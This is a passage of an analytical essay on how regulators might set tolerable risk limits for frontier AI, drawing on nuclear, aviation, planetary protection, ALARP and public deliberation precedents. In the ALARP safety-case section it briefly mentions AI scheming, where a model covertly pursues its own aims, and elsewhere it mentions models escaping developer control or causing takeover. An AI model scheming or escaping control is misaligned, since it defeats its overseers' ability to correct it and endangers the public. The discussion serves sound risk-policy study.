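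Russell's figure does match some criteria for worse events. India uses one in ten million a year as an indicative figure for early large releases, counting only faults inside the plant at full power. The stricter of the two British targets for an accident that kills 100 people is also one in ten million a year. New plants have to meet only the looser target, one in 100,000. The stricter one marks the level below which the regulator generally stops pressing for improvements. Both targets could change, because the regulator has put a new edition of its principles, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), out for consultation.

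If Russell had started from the corrected meltdown figure of 1 in 100,000 and required the risk of extinction to be 10 to 100 times lower, as he did in the interview, his limit would have been between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10 million a year. The higher limit is close to Compton's three in a million. A yearly extinction risk from AI of 1 in 1,000 would still be 1,000 to 10,000 times too high.

The source of the factor of 10 to 100 is less clear. The argument from the lesser harm shows only that regulators should tolerate no more risk of extinction than of a meltdown. To justify a stricter limit, a regulator needs a rule for how tolerance should fall as the harm grows. NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* quotes Russell urging governments to set an acceptable level for each type of consequence, and Dutch nuclear regulators already have a formula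 that sets limits by number of deaths. The yearly probability of killing n people off-site must stay below 0.001/n², so the limit is 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths and 1 in 1 billion for 1,000.

For 8 billion deaths, the Dutch formula gives about 1.6 × 10^-23 a year, even stricter than Tonn's 10^-20. If the British targets fell in proportion to the number of deaths, they would give between 10^-13 and 10^-15. Russell's limit looks lenient by comparison. But the Dutch regulators wrote their formula for deaths from the direct effects of radiation near a nuclear plant, and they had no reason to check whether it made sense for the whole human race.

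### Which standard is strictest

Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour sounds much stricter than any nuclear limit, but it applies separately to each failure condition, and the European guidance behind it assumes about a hundred of these per aircraft. Campos and colleagues instead treat it as a limit on catastrophic accidents overall and convert it to one per 114,155 years of continuous flight.

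The table compares aviation with the common nuclear benchmark of 1 in 100,000 a year. Price's figure of 100,000 airline flights a day, at an assumed average of two and a half hours each, gives about 90 million flight hours a year. The other assumptions are 30,000 airliners and 400 reactors worldwide.

| Unit | Aircraft, one failure condition | Aircraft, all hundred conditions | Reactor core damage |
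|---|---|---|---|
| Per hour of operation | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10 million | About 1 in 880 million |
| Per machine per year | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Whole world | One every 11 years | Nine a year | One every 250 years |

The limits for a single aircraft failure condition and for a reactor are almost the same per hour. Per machine per year, the aviation limit is about three times stricter, because an airliner spends most of the year on the ground. Added up over all machines worldwide, it is more than twenty times looser, because there are far more aircraft than reactors. If all hundred failure conditions are counted together, the aviation limit is looser by all three measures. Even in a common unit, the two limits aren't fully comparable, because a core can melt without killing anyone, whereas a catastrophic failure in flight usually kills people.

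Anyone who wants to apply the strictest standard to AI therefore has to choose a unit first, and decide whether a standard means what the rules allow or what an industry achieves. Aviation rules would allow nine catastrophic system failures a year worldwide, but airlines have about three serious accidents a year from all causes. Some nuclear rules limit changes in risk instead of its level. Hungary allows no change to a plant that would increase its risk. By that standard the strictest limit is zero added risk, and no developer could release a model that added any.

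Extinction risk is most naturally measured per year for the whole world, because extinction can happen only once and it doesn't matter which model causes it. Measured this way, the nuclear bound is loose. With 400 reactors, a yearly limit of 1 in 100,000 per reactor allows a 1 in 250 yearly chance of core damage somewhere. A limit of 1 in 1 million per reactor on large releases allows a 1 in 2,500 yearly chance of one somewhere. An AI industry with a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of extinction would meet the first worldwide bound but not the second.

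A defender of Russell's figure can fairly reply that no regulator ever approved a 1 in 250 chance, and that this tolerance is only implied by adding up many separate decisions in different countries. But that means no government has ever said how much risk of a meltdown the world as a whole should accept. The argument from consistency needs a limit that somebody endorses, and the limits regulators endorse apply to one reactor or one site.

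### Samples from Mars

Planetary protection, the effort to stop spacecraft from carrying life between worlds, has a standard for a harm that could be global. In 2012 the European Science Foundation advised the European Space Agency that missions bringing samples back from Mars should keep the chance of releasing even one unsterilised particle 0.01 micrometres or larger below one in a million.

The release of Martian microbes from a returned sample is closer to AI risk than a reactor accident is. The microbes may well not exist, but if they do, they could multiply and spread, and nobody could recall them. Regulators have no accident record to learn from, and the people at risk would have no say in the mission. The limit also predates any returned sample, which counters the objection that regulators can set limits only after seeing some accidents.

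However, the Mars standard limits the chance of a leak, which is an early step towards a catastrophe. For a leak to harm anyone, the particle would have to contain something alive that could survive and do damage on Earth. If one leaked particle in a million would cause a global disaster, the standard would allow a one in a trillion chance of disaster per mission. The 2026 proposal to ban AI systems with more than a one in a million chance of takeover and extinction applies the same number to the disaster itself, so it would be far more permissive than the Mars standard. A better counterpart would be a limit on the chance that a dangerous model escapes its developer's control, which is roughly what Russell asks for in the *AI Safety Index*.

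It is also easier to be strict about Mars samples. Engineers can add another seal to the container, and a delay makes scientists wait longer for results but leaves no patient without medicine. Space agencies have still made exceptions when caution had more immediate drawbacks. NASA quarantined the Apollo 11 astronauts in 1969 in case they had brought back lunar microbes, but only after opening their capsule in the Pacific, because the alternative was to leave the crew inside until a ship could lift it aboard.

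### Limits that are strict by mistake or because safety is cheap

The strictest rule is the most likely to be too strict. Suppose ten regulators aim at the same correct limit, and each misses by a random factor of up to ten in either direction. The strictest limit will typically be six or seven times too strict. In practice the errors can be much larger. The strictest figure in American law may be one that Congress never chose, a cancer risk of 1 in 19 billion that kept a dye off the market.

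But the argument from the lesser harm works with any limit that society would refuse to loosen, not just the strictest, and a lenient limit is harder to dismiss as a mistake. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil risk assessor who now works on AI, takes this approach. In well-run American refineries, the highest yearly risk that companies routinely accept from a single source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death. Where an accident could poison a nearby city, they demand several independent layers of protection, and they don't start an operation whose safety they can't establish. The essay contrasts these standards with a survey of AI experts, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5% or 10%.

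The engineer concedes that this compares the total risk from a whole field with the yearly risk from single projects, and that it leaves out the benefits of AI. Spreading the 5% over a century corrects the first problem and gives about 1 in 2,000 a year, still five times the yearly risk a refinery accepts for a single death. Some precedents are looser. NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a mission, but astronauts know the danger and volunteer for it, so their limit is of little use to a regulator setting one for people who never agreed to the risk.

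Strictness may also depend on how much safety costs. Canada, China, Hungary, South Korea, Romania and Slovenia all have core damage criteria of 1 in 10,000 for existing reactors and 1 in 100,000 for new ones, although some of these figures are objectives and the Canadian figure for existing plants comes from the operator. Gordon and colleagues attribute the stricter criteria for new designs to modern expectations of safety. Cost must also matter, since changing a design is much cheaper than rebuilding a reactor. Regulators accept ten times the risk in existing plants, where reducing it is harder, even though a meltdown would be about as bad in either kind of plant.

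This is a counterexample to the idea that equal harms must have equal limits, and it shows why the second premise has to mention the cost of safeguards. Nobody knows what it would cost to make frontier AI as safe as a new reactor, or whether anyone could do it at present. If developers could comply only by stopping, the limit would mean losing everything AI would have provided. But a developer that hasn't yet trained its next model is more like the designer of a new reactor than the owner of an old one, because it can still change the plan.

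### Consistency in the other direction

A government can also remove an inconsistency by loosening its stricter rule, as World Trade Organization (WTO) law illustrates. The WTO's sanitary agreement covers food safety and protection against pests and diseases. Article 5.5 of the agreement requires governments to avoid "arbitrary or unjustifiable distinctions" between the levels of protection they choose in different situations, when those distinctions result in discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade.

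Canada used this article against Australia, which banned imports of uncooked salmon because they might carry fish diseases. Australia's draft risk assessment in 1995 recommended admitting some salmon under conditions, but the final version in 1996 opposed it. Meanwhile, Australia admitted live ornamental fish and herring for use as bait, which posed at least as great a risk of disease. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that Australia had breached Article 5.5.

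The ruling left Australia to decide how to become consistent. The Appellate Body accepted that a country may aim for zero risk, so Article 5.5 would have allowed Australia to keep salmon out if it also banned the bait and ornamental fish. In 1999 Australia instead admitted salmon under conditions and tightened its controls on bait and ornamental fish. In 2000 a second panel objected to some of the conditions on salmon, and Australia eased them. Congress's 1996 exemption for pesticide residues was part of a similar compromise, which also tightened the looser rule for raw food.

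The legal duty is also weaker than levelling up requires. In an earlier dispute over hormone-treated beef, the Appellate Body said that Article 5.5 does not require perfect consistency, because governments choose levels of protection at different times as risks come up. The article applies only to comparable situations, such as two kinds of fish that could carry the same disease. A reactor and an AI model have nothing so specific in common, so a trade lawyer would probably never reach the question of whether the difference between their limits was arbitrary.

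Outside legal contexts, a government that tolerated a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of extinction from AI could make its policies consistent by allowing every nuclear reactor the same risk of a meltdown. If every country did this, one of the world's 400 reactors would melt down about every two and a half years. Most people would surely rather tighten the AI limit than accept that, and the argument from the lesser harm gives them a good reason to. It gives no such reason to someone who would accept both risks, or who thinks the benefits of AI justify the difference between the two limits.

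## Reasonable practicability and gross disproportion instead of a fixed limit

Regulators who accept ten times as much risk from an old reactor as from a new one may still be applying the same rule to both. British safety law has such a rule, called "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). It mostly leaves open how much risk is too much, and requires whoever creates a risk to keep reducing it until the burden of the next step would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If ALARP works for AI, a regulator could require developers to reduce risk without first deciding what probability of catastrophe is tolerable.

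### A roof fall in a coal mine

The rule comes from a case about a miner named Edwards, who died when part of an underground roadway collapsed on him. According to the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*, his widow sued the National Coal Board, which argued that shoring up the roadway would have been prohibitively expensive. The Coal Mines Act 1911 gave mine owners an absolute duty to make such roads secure. An owner could escape liability only by proving that doing so was not reasonably practicable, according to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017).

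The Court of Appeal found for the widow in 1949. Lord Justice Asquith said that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and is excused from acting only if the owner proves that this sacrifice is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The court added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry.

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires every employer to protect employees "so far as is reasonably practicable", and makes failure a crime. As in Edwards, the employer has to prove that it did enough. This reverses the usual burden of proof, which falls on the prosecutor.

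*ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives two easy cases. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

Most cases don't require a cost-benefit analysis. Inspectors compare an employer's precautions with good practice, meaning standards that HSE, after consulting employers, unions and others, has recognised as satisfying the law. An employer that wants to use a different method must show that it controls the risk at least as well. The employer can't use a cost-benefit analysis to justify doing less than good practice requires.

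HSE tells its inspectors not to enforce a standard as good practice just because a few employers have adopted it, and it lets those employers return to the ordinary standard. Under the same approach, an AI developer with unusually strict safeguards could relax them unless a regulator had already recognised them as good practice.

### Three bands of risk

HSE acknowledged in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) that a rule about effort, which compares costs with benefits, puts no upper bound on risk. HSE believes that society finds some risks unacceptable whatever the benefits, so it sorts risks into three bands, an approach it first developed for nuclear power stations.

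| Band | Yearly risk of death for one person | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop, barring exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable if ALARP | In between | Adopt every measure whose cost is not grossly disproportionate |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1 million | Usually nothing more, unless a further measure is reasonably practicable |

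HSE describes these figures as guidelines and notes that the upper limits "rarely bite", because most British industries do much better.

HSE also sets a limit on societal risk, for accidents that kill many people. It considers the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at one major industrial site intolerable if the estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. This figure goes back to studies of the industrial installations at Canvey Island. Parliament discussed the studies, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after some improvements. HSE warns that the resulting criteria may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium, so they can hardly be applied to AI as they stand.

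At the chlorine depot, each resident's 1 in 50,000 yearly risk falls in the middle band. The tank's 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing 1,000 people is within the Canvey limit as written, but ten times too high if the limit tightens in proportion to the number of deaths.

### How gross a disproportion has to be

The disproportion factor is the multiple by which a measure's cost must exceed its benefit before an operator may refuse it. HSE has no formula for it, and the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what to take into account. HSE's nuclear inspectors start from figures HSE submitted to a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

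The pipeline operators' trade association, UKOPA, has a simpler rule. Its *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026) recommends a disproportion factor of 10 unless a company has already set its own. It values preventing a death at about £2.5 million, which is HSE's 2001 figure of £1 million adjusted for inflation. HSE took the £1 million from the government's appraisals of road schemes.

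The factor can decide a case. The depot's second wall costs $50 million per life saved, five times the regulator's $10 million value of a life, so a factor of 10 would require the wall and a factor of 2 would not. Since the residents' risk lies between the low and high ends of the band, a regulator might choose a factor between those two. If the factor rises linearly with the risk, it is about 3.5 and the operator may leave the wall unbuilt. If it rises by the same amount each time the risk doubles, it is about 7 and the operator must build the wall.

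A factor above 1 also conflicts with the reformers' standard of equal cost per life and with ordinary cost-benefit analysis. *ALARP—What does it really mean?* (Jones-Lee and Aven, 2011) tries to resolve the conflict with cost-benefit analysis. One defence of the factor is that operators impose these risks on other people and have an interest in overstating what safety costs. That seems a good reason for some bias towards safety, but it doesn't explain why the factor should be 10.

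The test is also under legal and political pressure. In *Baker*, a case that Britain's highest court decided in 2011, Lord Mance called it an "unjustified gloss" on the law's wording, according to the health and safety magazine SHP. In November 2025 a government taskforce on nuclear regulation complained of disproportionate decisions. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the taskforce wanted the government, not individual regulators, to define tolerable risk as a benchmark for applying ALARP.

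The government accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations in March 2026 (Innovation News Network, *Reforming nuclear regulation*, 2026). *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that by late September some of the promised clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late. American regulators, as described earlier, propose to drop their own version of the principle for radiation. Someone who prefers ALARP because fixed limits are political would therefore find that ALARP is political too.

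### The European Commission's challenge

The European Commission once tried to have the British qualification declared unlawful. It argued that Britain, by letting employers plead gross disproportion, breached a 1989 EU directive that requires employers to ensure workers' safety "in every aspect related to the work". The directive's preamble adds that safety should not be subordinated to purely economic considerations. Britain replied that the defence was narrow, that its courts ignored what an employer could afford, and that it had long had one of the lowest numbers of workplace accidents in the EU.

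The European Court of Justice dismissed the case in June 2007. In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007), it held that the directive does not make employers liable regardless of fault, and that the Commission had failed to prove the rest of its case. HSE, the regulator, somewhat overstated the ruling in *European Court supports UK safety laws* (2007) when it announced that the court had upheld a key element of British law. In *Being reasonable*, McDonald pointed out that the matter might not end there, because the court's adviser had supported the dismissal but expressed doubts about clauses like the British one.

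The Commission conceded that employers need not provide a workplace without risk, but it never made clear how much more the directive required than the British rule did. Critics of applying ALARP to AI would have the same problem, because unless they want zero risk, they need some other account of when a developer has done enough.

### A one in a million reduction in extinction risk

Suppose a safeguard would reduce the chance that an AI system kills everyone by one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, that saves 8,000 lives in expectation. At a round £2 million per life, the benefit is £16 billion. With a gross disproportion factor of 10, the developer may refuse the safeguard only if it costs more than £160 billion.

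A British regulator might count only the roughly 70 million people living in the United Kingdom, or it might count future generations. The table uses 10^13 people for future generations, the bottom of the range that AI Impacts applied to Compton's limit.

| Who counts | Expected lives saved | Benefit | Refusal allowed above, with a factor of 2 | Refusal allowed above, with a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
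| UK population | 70 | £140 million | £280 million | £1.4 billion |
| Everyone alive | 8,000 | £16 billion | £32 billion | £160 billion |
| Future people too | 10 million | £20 trillion | £40 trillion | £200 trillion |

Counting everyone in the world instead of only people in Britain raises the threshold 114-fold, whereas the disputed range of the disproportion factor changes it only fivefold. If future people also count, a developer could have to spend more than the world's annual output. British law on reasonable practicability doesn't settle who should count, because the question hardly arises for hazards like refinery explosions, which kill people nearby.

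Still, many decisions would be the same whatever the regulator assumed. A £500 million safeguard would be compulsory in five of the six cases. A small developer couldn't avoid the requirement by saying it can't afford the safeguard, because HSE does not consider ability to pay.

The threshold depends just as much on the estimate that the safeguard reduces the risk by one in a million. If the reduction were only one in a billion, the worldwide threshold with a factor of 10 would fall from £160 billion to £160 million. Nobody can currently measure such differences for AI.

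### ALARP in work on AI safety cases

British operators of some major hazards use a safety case to show that they have met the ALARP standard. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares safety cases for AI with those made by safety engineers and finds large gaps. AI researchers mostly argue that a finished model is safe to deploy because tests have found nothing dangerous. Safety engineers build the argument from the start of design, so the case for an aircraft's safety rests on decisions made throughout its development as well as on test flights.

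ALARP gives a developer a reason to start reducing risk early, since a safeguard usually costs less before the design is fixed. Feakins and colleagues apply it to a different problem, which is that an existential catastrophe seems infinitely severe, so even a negligible chance of one would appear to rule out deployment. They suggest ALARP eases this problem, because whoever is responsible for the risk might still deploy the system once further reductions would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

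This doesn't work if the severity is infinite. Any reduction in the probability would be worth an infinite amount, no finite cost could be disproportionate to it, and the developer would have to adopt every measure that helped at all. The sums above avoid this only by valuing the death of everyone alive at £16 quadrillion (8 billion lives at £2 million each). That is a judgement about how bad extinction is, and someone who rejects it will not accept the ALARP result either.

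Feakins and colleagues also say that the "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risk. In their example, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported cutting the risk of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%, and the developer might accept what is left. In Britain an operator makes that decision first, but inspectors can challenge it and a court can overrule it. Without that outside check, ALARP would let AI developers keep setting their own tolerances.

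In *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025), Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, some of whom work at HSE, give a worked calculation for a much narrower system. They trained an image classifier to find defects in X-ray pictures of welds, tested it on 246 pictures, and compared three ways of inspecting welds: a human inspector, assumed to be perfect, at £350 a picture; the classifier alone; and a hybrid in which the inspector checks any picture where the classifier reports one of the two more serious defects.

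The hybrid cost £44 on average for a sound weld and £3,441 for a cracked one. The inspector cost £1,350 for a cracked weld, less than the hybrid, because the hybrid's classifier sometimes missed cracks, which could lead to an expensive failure. If the three kinds of defect are equally common, the hybrid is the best choice when more than about 84.5% of welds are sound.

Di Francesco and colleagues then calculated that further testing of the classifier on 100 pictures of welds with one type of defect would be worth at most £5,107. They treat the risk as ALARP once further testing would cost more than it is worth. This is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, without the bias towards safety that British courts and regulators add. With a disproportion factor of 10, the operator might have to spend up to about £51,000.

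The method suits welds because engineers can count how often the classifier misses a crack and estimate the cost of a failed weld. There is no record of AI catastrophes, so the same calculation for frontier AI would rest mostly on judgement.

### Borrowed numbers and missing good practice

ALARP therefore still needs numbers, and the ones Britain uses have political and institutional origins much like those of fixed limits. The value of a life came from road appraisals, the usual disproportion factors came from a submission to a reactor inquiry, and the limit on large accidents came from a decision about Canvey Island. A critic of borrowed limits could object to all three.

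The best reply is that these numbers matter only for safeguards near the threshold. A developer that skips a £10 million safeguard that would save 8,000 lives in expectation is in breach whether the factor is 2 or 10. A regulator can also apply one test of effort everywhere and still accept different levels of risk, as with the reformers' equal cost per life. HSE acknowledges in a document on nuclear safety that its limits need not be the same in every industry.

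A harder problem is that AI has little of the good practice that British regulators rely on to avoid most of these calculations. HSE assumes that the people who adopted a standard struck the right balance between cost and risk at the time. Nobody has struck that balance for frontier AI, and Feakins and colleagues note that the field lacks the industry standards that engineers elsewhere use to derive safety requirements. The EU's Code of Practice could be a starting point, but it lets each provider decide what risk is acceptable.

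HSE has a procedure for new technologies. Operators should follow existing good practice where it applies, then look for further measures and presume they have to adopt them. The pipeline guidance adds that if nobody can assess a measure's benefit with enough certainty, the operator should take a precautionary approach.

This rule would be very demanding if applied to AI. With a disproportion factor of 10, a developer could refuse a £10 billion safeguard only by showing that it reduces extinction risk by less than about 1 in 16 million, and no existing test could show that. Taken literally, the rule would force developers to buy almost any expensive safeguard that might work. A regulator would have to require some evidence that a measure helps before the burden of proof passes to the developer, and decide how much evidence is enough.

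### Losing a race as a cost of safety

An AI developer could argue that the main cost of a safeguard is delay, which might let a rival take its customers or another country take the lead. There is precedent for counting such losses, since the British Ministry of Defence (2019) includes "loss of defence capability" among the costs it weighs under ALARP. If a government valued its lead in AI at hundreds of billions of pounds, its developers could refuse many of the safeguards in the example above.

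HSE's principles give some grounds for resisting this. They allow an employer to count lost productivity that results directly from a measure, so some of the cost of a delay would qualify. But in working out what a measure costs, HSE doesn't let employers subtract gains from a better commercial reputation or profits that depend on the state of the market. It would be odd to leave out those gains but count the matching losses. Also, customers who move to a rival still get a service, so most of what one company loses isn't a loss to society.

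Developers might reply that a less careful rival would make everyone less safe. HSE discusses a similar case, in which a railway raises its fares and some passengers switch to driving, which is more dangerous. The railway needn't consider that added danger because it doesn't control what the passengers do, but the government may consider it. By the same reasoning, a developer couldn't use a rival's carelessness as an excuse, but a government could take it into account when deciding how strict to be with all developers.

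### Large risks that are expensive to reduce

Suppose a system has a 5% chance of killing everyone, and the only remaining safeguard would cost £200 billion and reduce that chance by one in a million. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer may refuse the safeguard because its cost exceeds the £160 billion threshold. The 5% risk would then count as being as low as reasonably practicable.

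HSE's upper band is meant to prevent this result. A 5% risk is far above its limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public. But that limit is for individual risk, and applied to extinction it would allow 800,000 expected deaths a year. If the Canvey Island limit were tightened in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for 8 billion deaths would be about 1 in 800 billion a year. An AI regulator that adds a ceiling to ALARP therefore has to choose between limits that differ by a factor of 80 million.

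One way to avoid choosing is to treat cancelling the system as another safety measure. Cancellation removes the whole risk, and the developer may refuse it only if the lost benefits are grossly disproportionate to the risk removed. For a system worth £1 trillion and a disproportion factor of 10, the highest acceptable risk is about 1 in 160,000. ALARP therefore produces a limit without a separate ceiling. But this limit is the break-even risk from a cost-benefit analysis that counts each death ten times, so it depends on a forecast of what AI will be worth.

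HSE can also justify a ban without estimating a probability. It considers a ban when a risk is so high, and so hard to control, that nobody could be confident that any reasonable control would work. Britain banned 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, on these grounds in 1967 because it tends to turn into vapour, which made exposure very difficult to prevent. A regulator could apply the same test to an AI system if no evaluator could be confident that its safeguards would hold. However, manufacturers had alternatives to the chemical, and there might be no substitute for the most capable AI systems.

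French railways use another rule, GAMAB, under which a new transport system must be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. HSE has a similar principle that standards should improve or at least stay the same. The rule suits the weld classifier because human inspectors already do the same job. The right baseline for a new general-purpose model is much less clear. If the baseline is the previous model, and that model carried a 1 in 1,000 risk, the new one may carry the same risk, and the total nearly doubles if people keep using both.

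The baseline could instead be the world without the new model. A developer would then have to show that its model removes at least as much catastrophic risk as it adds, for example by helping to stop pandemics. A regulator could adopt this rule without choosing a tolerable probability, but developers can't yet estimate either the added or the removed risk with much confidence.

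## Setting the limit by public deliberation

Advocates of public deliberation think politics is the right way to set a risk limit. They consider a limit defensible if the people who bear the risk had a fair say in choosing it, even if nobody can derive the number from anything else. Critics of borrowed limits, by contrast, would fault the Canvey Island figure because it came from a political decision, in which British ministers judged the risk there just tolerable. Public deliberation about AI would also produce a limit chosen for AI, unlike one borrowed from Congress's vote on food additives.

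### Rights, better answers and authority

This view combines three claims:

1. The people who bear a risk have a right to decide whether to accept it.
2. Deliberation among many different people finds better answers than experts or officials find alone.
3. A limit that people have decided on binds them because they decided on it.

Suppose the depot's town votes, by 51% to 49%, to limit the yearly chance of a tank burst to 1 in 100,000. If residents have a right to decide, they should get a vote, but a poll without discussion would satisfy that right just as well. If deliberation finds better answers, the result is evidence that the limit is about right, and residents should change it when they get better evidence. If the decision itself has authority, the depot's owner and the losing 49% have to comply even if they are sure the limit is wrong.

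In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that avoiding extinction is a communal project, so anyone who excludes people's views from it needs a compelling reason. They also expect including more people to produce better answers, citing work by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which a diverse group of problem-solvers beat a less diverse group whose members were individually more accurate. The political theorist Hélène Landemore builds on this work to argue that inclusive democracies should, on average, choose better than a wise few.

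However, the problem-solvers in Hong and Page's model all agree on which solutions are better, so when one gets stuck, another can find what everyone accepts as an improvement. Citizens could help in this way with questions such as how a safeguard might fail. But they may never agree on how much risk of catastrophe a cure for cancer would be worth, and then no answer would count as an improvement for everyone.

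The claim about authority is a better reply to the charge of arbitrariness. Residents can have good reason to obey a limit of 1 in 100,000 even if 1 in 80,000 would have served equally well, because the town needs one limit and chose this one fairly. But later decisions have authority too. Voters elected both the administration that put a dollar value on deaths from soot in 2024 and the one that stopped doing so in 2026. Anyone who thinks only one of those decisions deserves respect has to explain why officials reached it in a better way. A natural answer is open consultation with published reasons, which two nuclear regulators tried in the 1980s.

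### The NRC's tenth of a percent

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission and the NRC's own inquiry both urged the agency to explain how safe it wanted reactors to be. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history from 2025, recounts what followed:

1. In October 1980 the agency's expert advisers proposed trial limits as a starting point for discussion. They gave accidents with many early deaths extra weight, using an exponent of 1.2.
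2. In 1981 the NRC held two workshops with people from industry, public interest groups and universities.
3. In February 1982 it published a proposal for comment. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the neighbours' existing risk of dying in an accident, and no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer.
4. In 1983 it adopted a revised version for a two-year trial.
5. In August 1986 it issued the final policy.

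Accidents then killed roughly 1 in 2,000 Americans a year and cancer about 1 in 500, so the goals allowed yearly risks of about 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000.

The commenters wanted very different things. Cochran, MacLean and colleagues (1981), in *Comments on the NRC Office of Policy Evaluation's "Discussion Paper"*, responded to an early draft on behalf of critics of the industry, including the Union of Concerned Scientists. A summary of comments kept by the NRC shows that electricity companies backed the approach of their trade group, the Atomic Industrial Forum. It also shows that one citizen considered any release of radiation a violation of natural rights, so no percentage above zero could have satisfied that person. Another submission, listed as NRC's *Comments on NUREG-0880*, rejected any attempt by the agency to define acceptable risks, and perhaps no percentage at all could have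 met that objection.

In 1986 the commissioners kept the 0.1% figure from the 1982 proposal, explaining that it was low enough for people near a plant to have "no special concern" about living there. This is a prediction about how the neighbours would feel, and it doesn't explain why 0.1% would reassure them when 0.2% would not.

Comments from advisers, industry and the public did lead to other changes. In 1982 the NRC wanted to weigh the costs and benefits of further safety measures even at plants that met the goals. In 1983 it limited this cost-benefit test to plants that missed the goals, and in 1986 it dropped the test from the policy. It also began to average cancer risk over people within 10 miles of a plant instead of 50, which made the goal harder to meet because the dose is highest near the plant. NRC staff and the expert advisers had recommended that change.

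The NRC also told its staff not to treat the goals as a substitute for its regulations or as the only basis for a licensing decision, so plants did not strictly have to meet them. The public did not choose the figure either, which makes the goals a poor example of a figure that binds because the public decided on it.

### The British limits after Sizewell

Britain's public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor sat for 340 days, heard 195 witnesses and received over 4,000 letters of objection, according to the economist John Kay's *Meeting of closed minds*. Sir Frank Layfield, who ran it, concluded in 1986 that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, but that people had too little information to form an opinion. He recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond.

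The result was the Health and Safety Executive's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988). A minister described it to the House of Lords as a contribution to public discussion (Hansard, 1988). HSE invited comments, published them and gave evidence to the next big inquiry, which was into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point. It revised the document in 1992.

HSE based its limit for workers on the riskiest jobs that large groups of people ordinarily accept, such as work at the coalface. These jobs carry a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 1,000. HSE left out a few smaller groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots. It then said the limit for the public clearly had to be at least ten times stricter, which gives 1 in 10,000. It gave no calculation for the factor of ten, though it noted that the result happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident.

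Michael Barnes, the lawyer who ran the Hinkley inquiry, wanted a limit of 1 in 100,000 for the public. The Health and Safety Executive kept 1 in 10,000 for industrial plants in general but adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, partly because they could broadly meet it. He also proposed an average of 1 in 5,000 for workers, which the Executive declined to make a regulatory limit because a company could change the average by counting different workers.

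| Figure | Early version | After consultation |
|---|---|---|
| US: added risk, as a share of existing risks | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| US: area for averaging cancer risk | Within 50 miles | Within 10 miles |
| UK: yearly risk to the public from any large plant | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| UK: yearly risk to the public from a new nuclear station | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The British public had more influence than the American public, though mostly indirectly. The Sizewell inquiry made a regulator explain its limits, and the Hinkley inquiry made one of them ten times stricter. But in both countries officials, not ordinary citizens, chose the main numerical limits. They did so by comparing nuclear power with risks that people already ran, much as someone borrowing a limit for AI would. HSE left it to Parliament and the public to weigh the benefits of nuclear power against the risks.

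Kay doubts that the Sizewell inquiry found a good answer. He argues that the reactor would not have made economic sense even at twice the wholesale price of electricity. If he is right, 340 days of hearings did not prevent an expensive mistake. But his complaint is about cost, not safety. The inquiry also relied on lawyers questioning expert witnesses, so it is a weak test of what ordinary citizens would decide after talking to one another.

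### Proposals for AI

Campos and colleagues want regulators to set the risk tolerance for AI through a democratically legitimate process, and say developers should consult the public until that happens. They cite the American aviation limit of one in a billion per flight hour as an example of how other industries set their tolerance. It is a good example of a public authority making the decision instead of companies, but passengers had little say in the decision.

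Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose certifying AI systems in two stages. An authority first sets an acceptable failure rate and the conditions under which the system must meet it, and a statistical test then checks whether the system does. They argue that engineering alone can't determine the acceptable rate, and compare it to a speed limit, which reflects how many deaths a society will accept in return for faster travel.

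Levy and Perl therefore call for "structured public deliberation" on acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI. They liken this to the expert consensus behind the aviation limit, but they don't say who should take part or how participants should decide. In their worked example, an automatic braking system for cars, they use aviation's limit of one in a billion per hour. A regulator that waits for the public to deliberate will probably do the same. They leave the governance of general-purpose models as an open problem, so their proposal mostly covers narrower systems than the ones that might cause a catastrophe.

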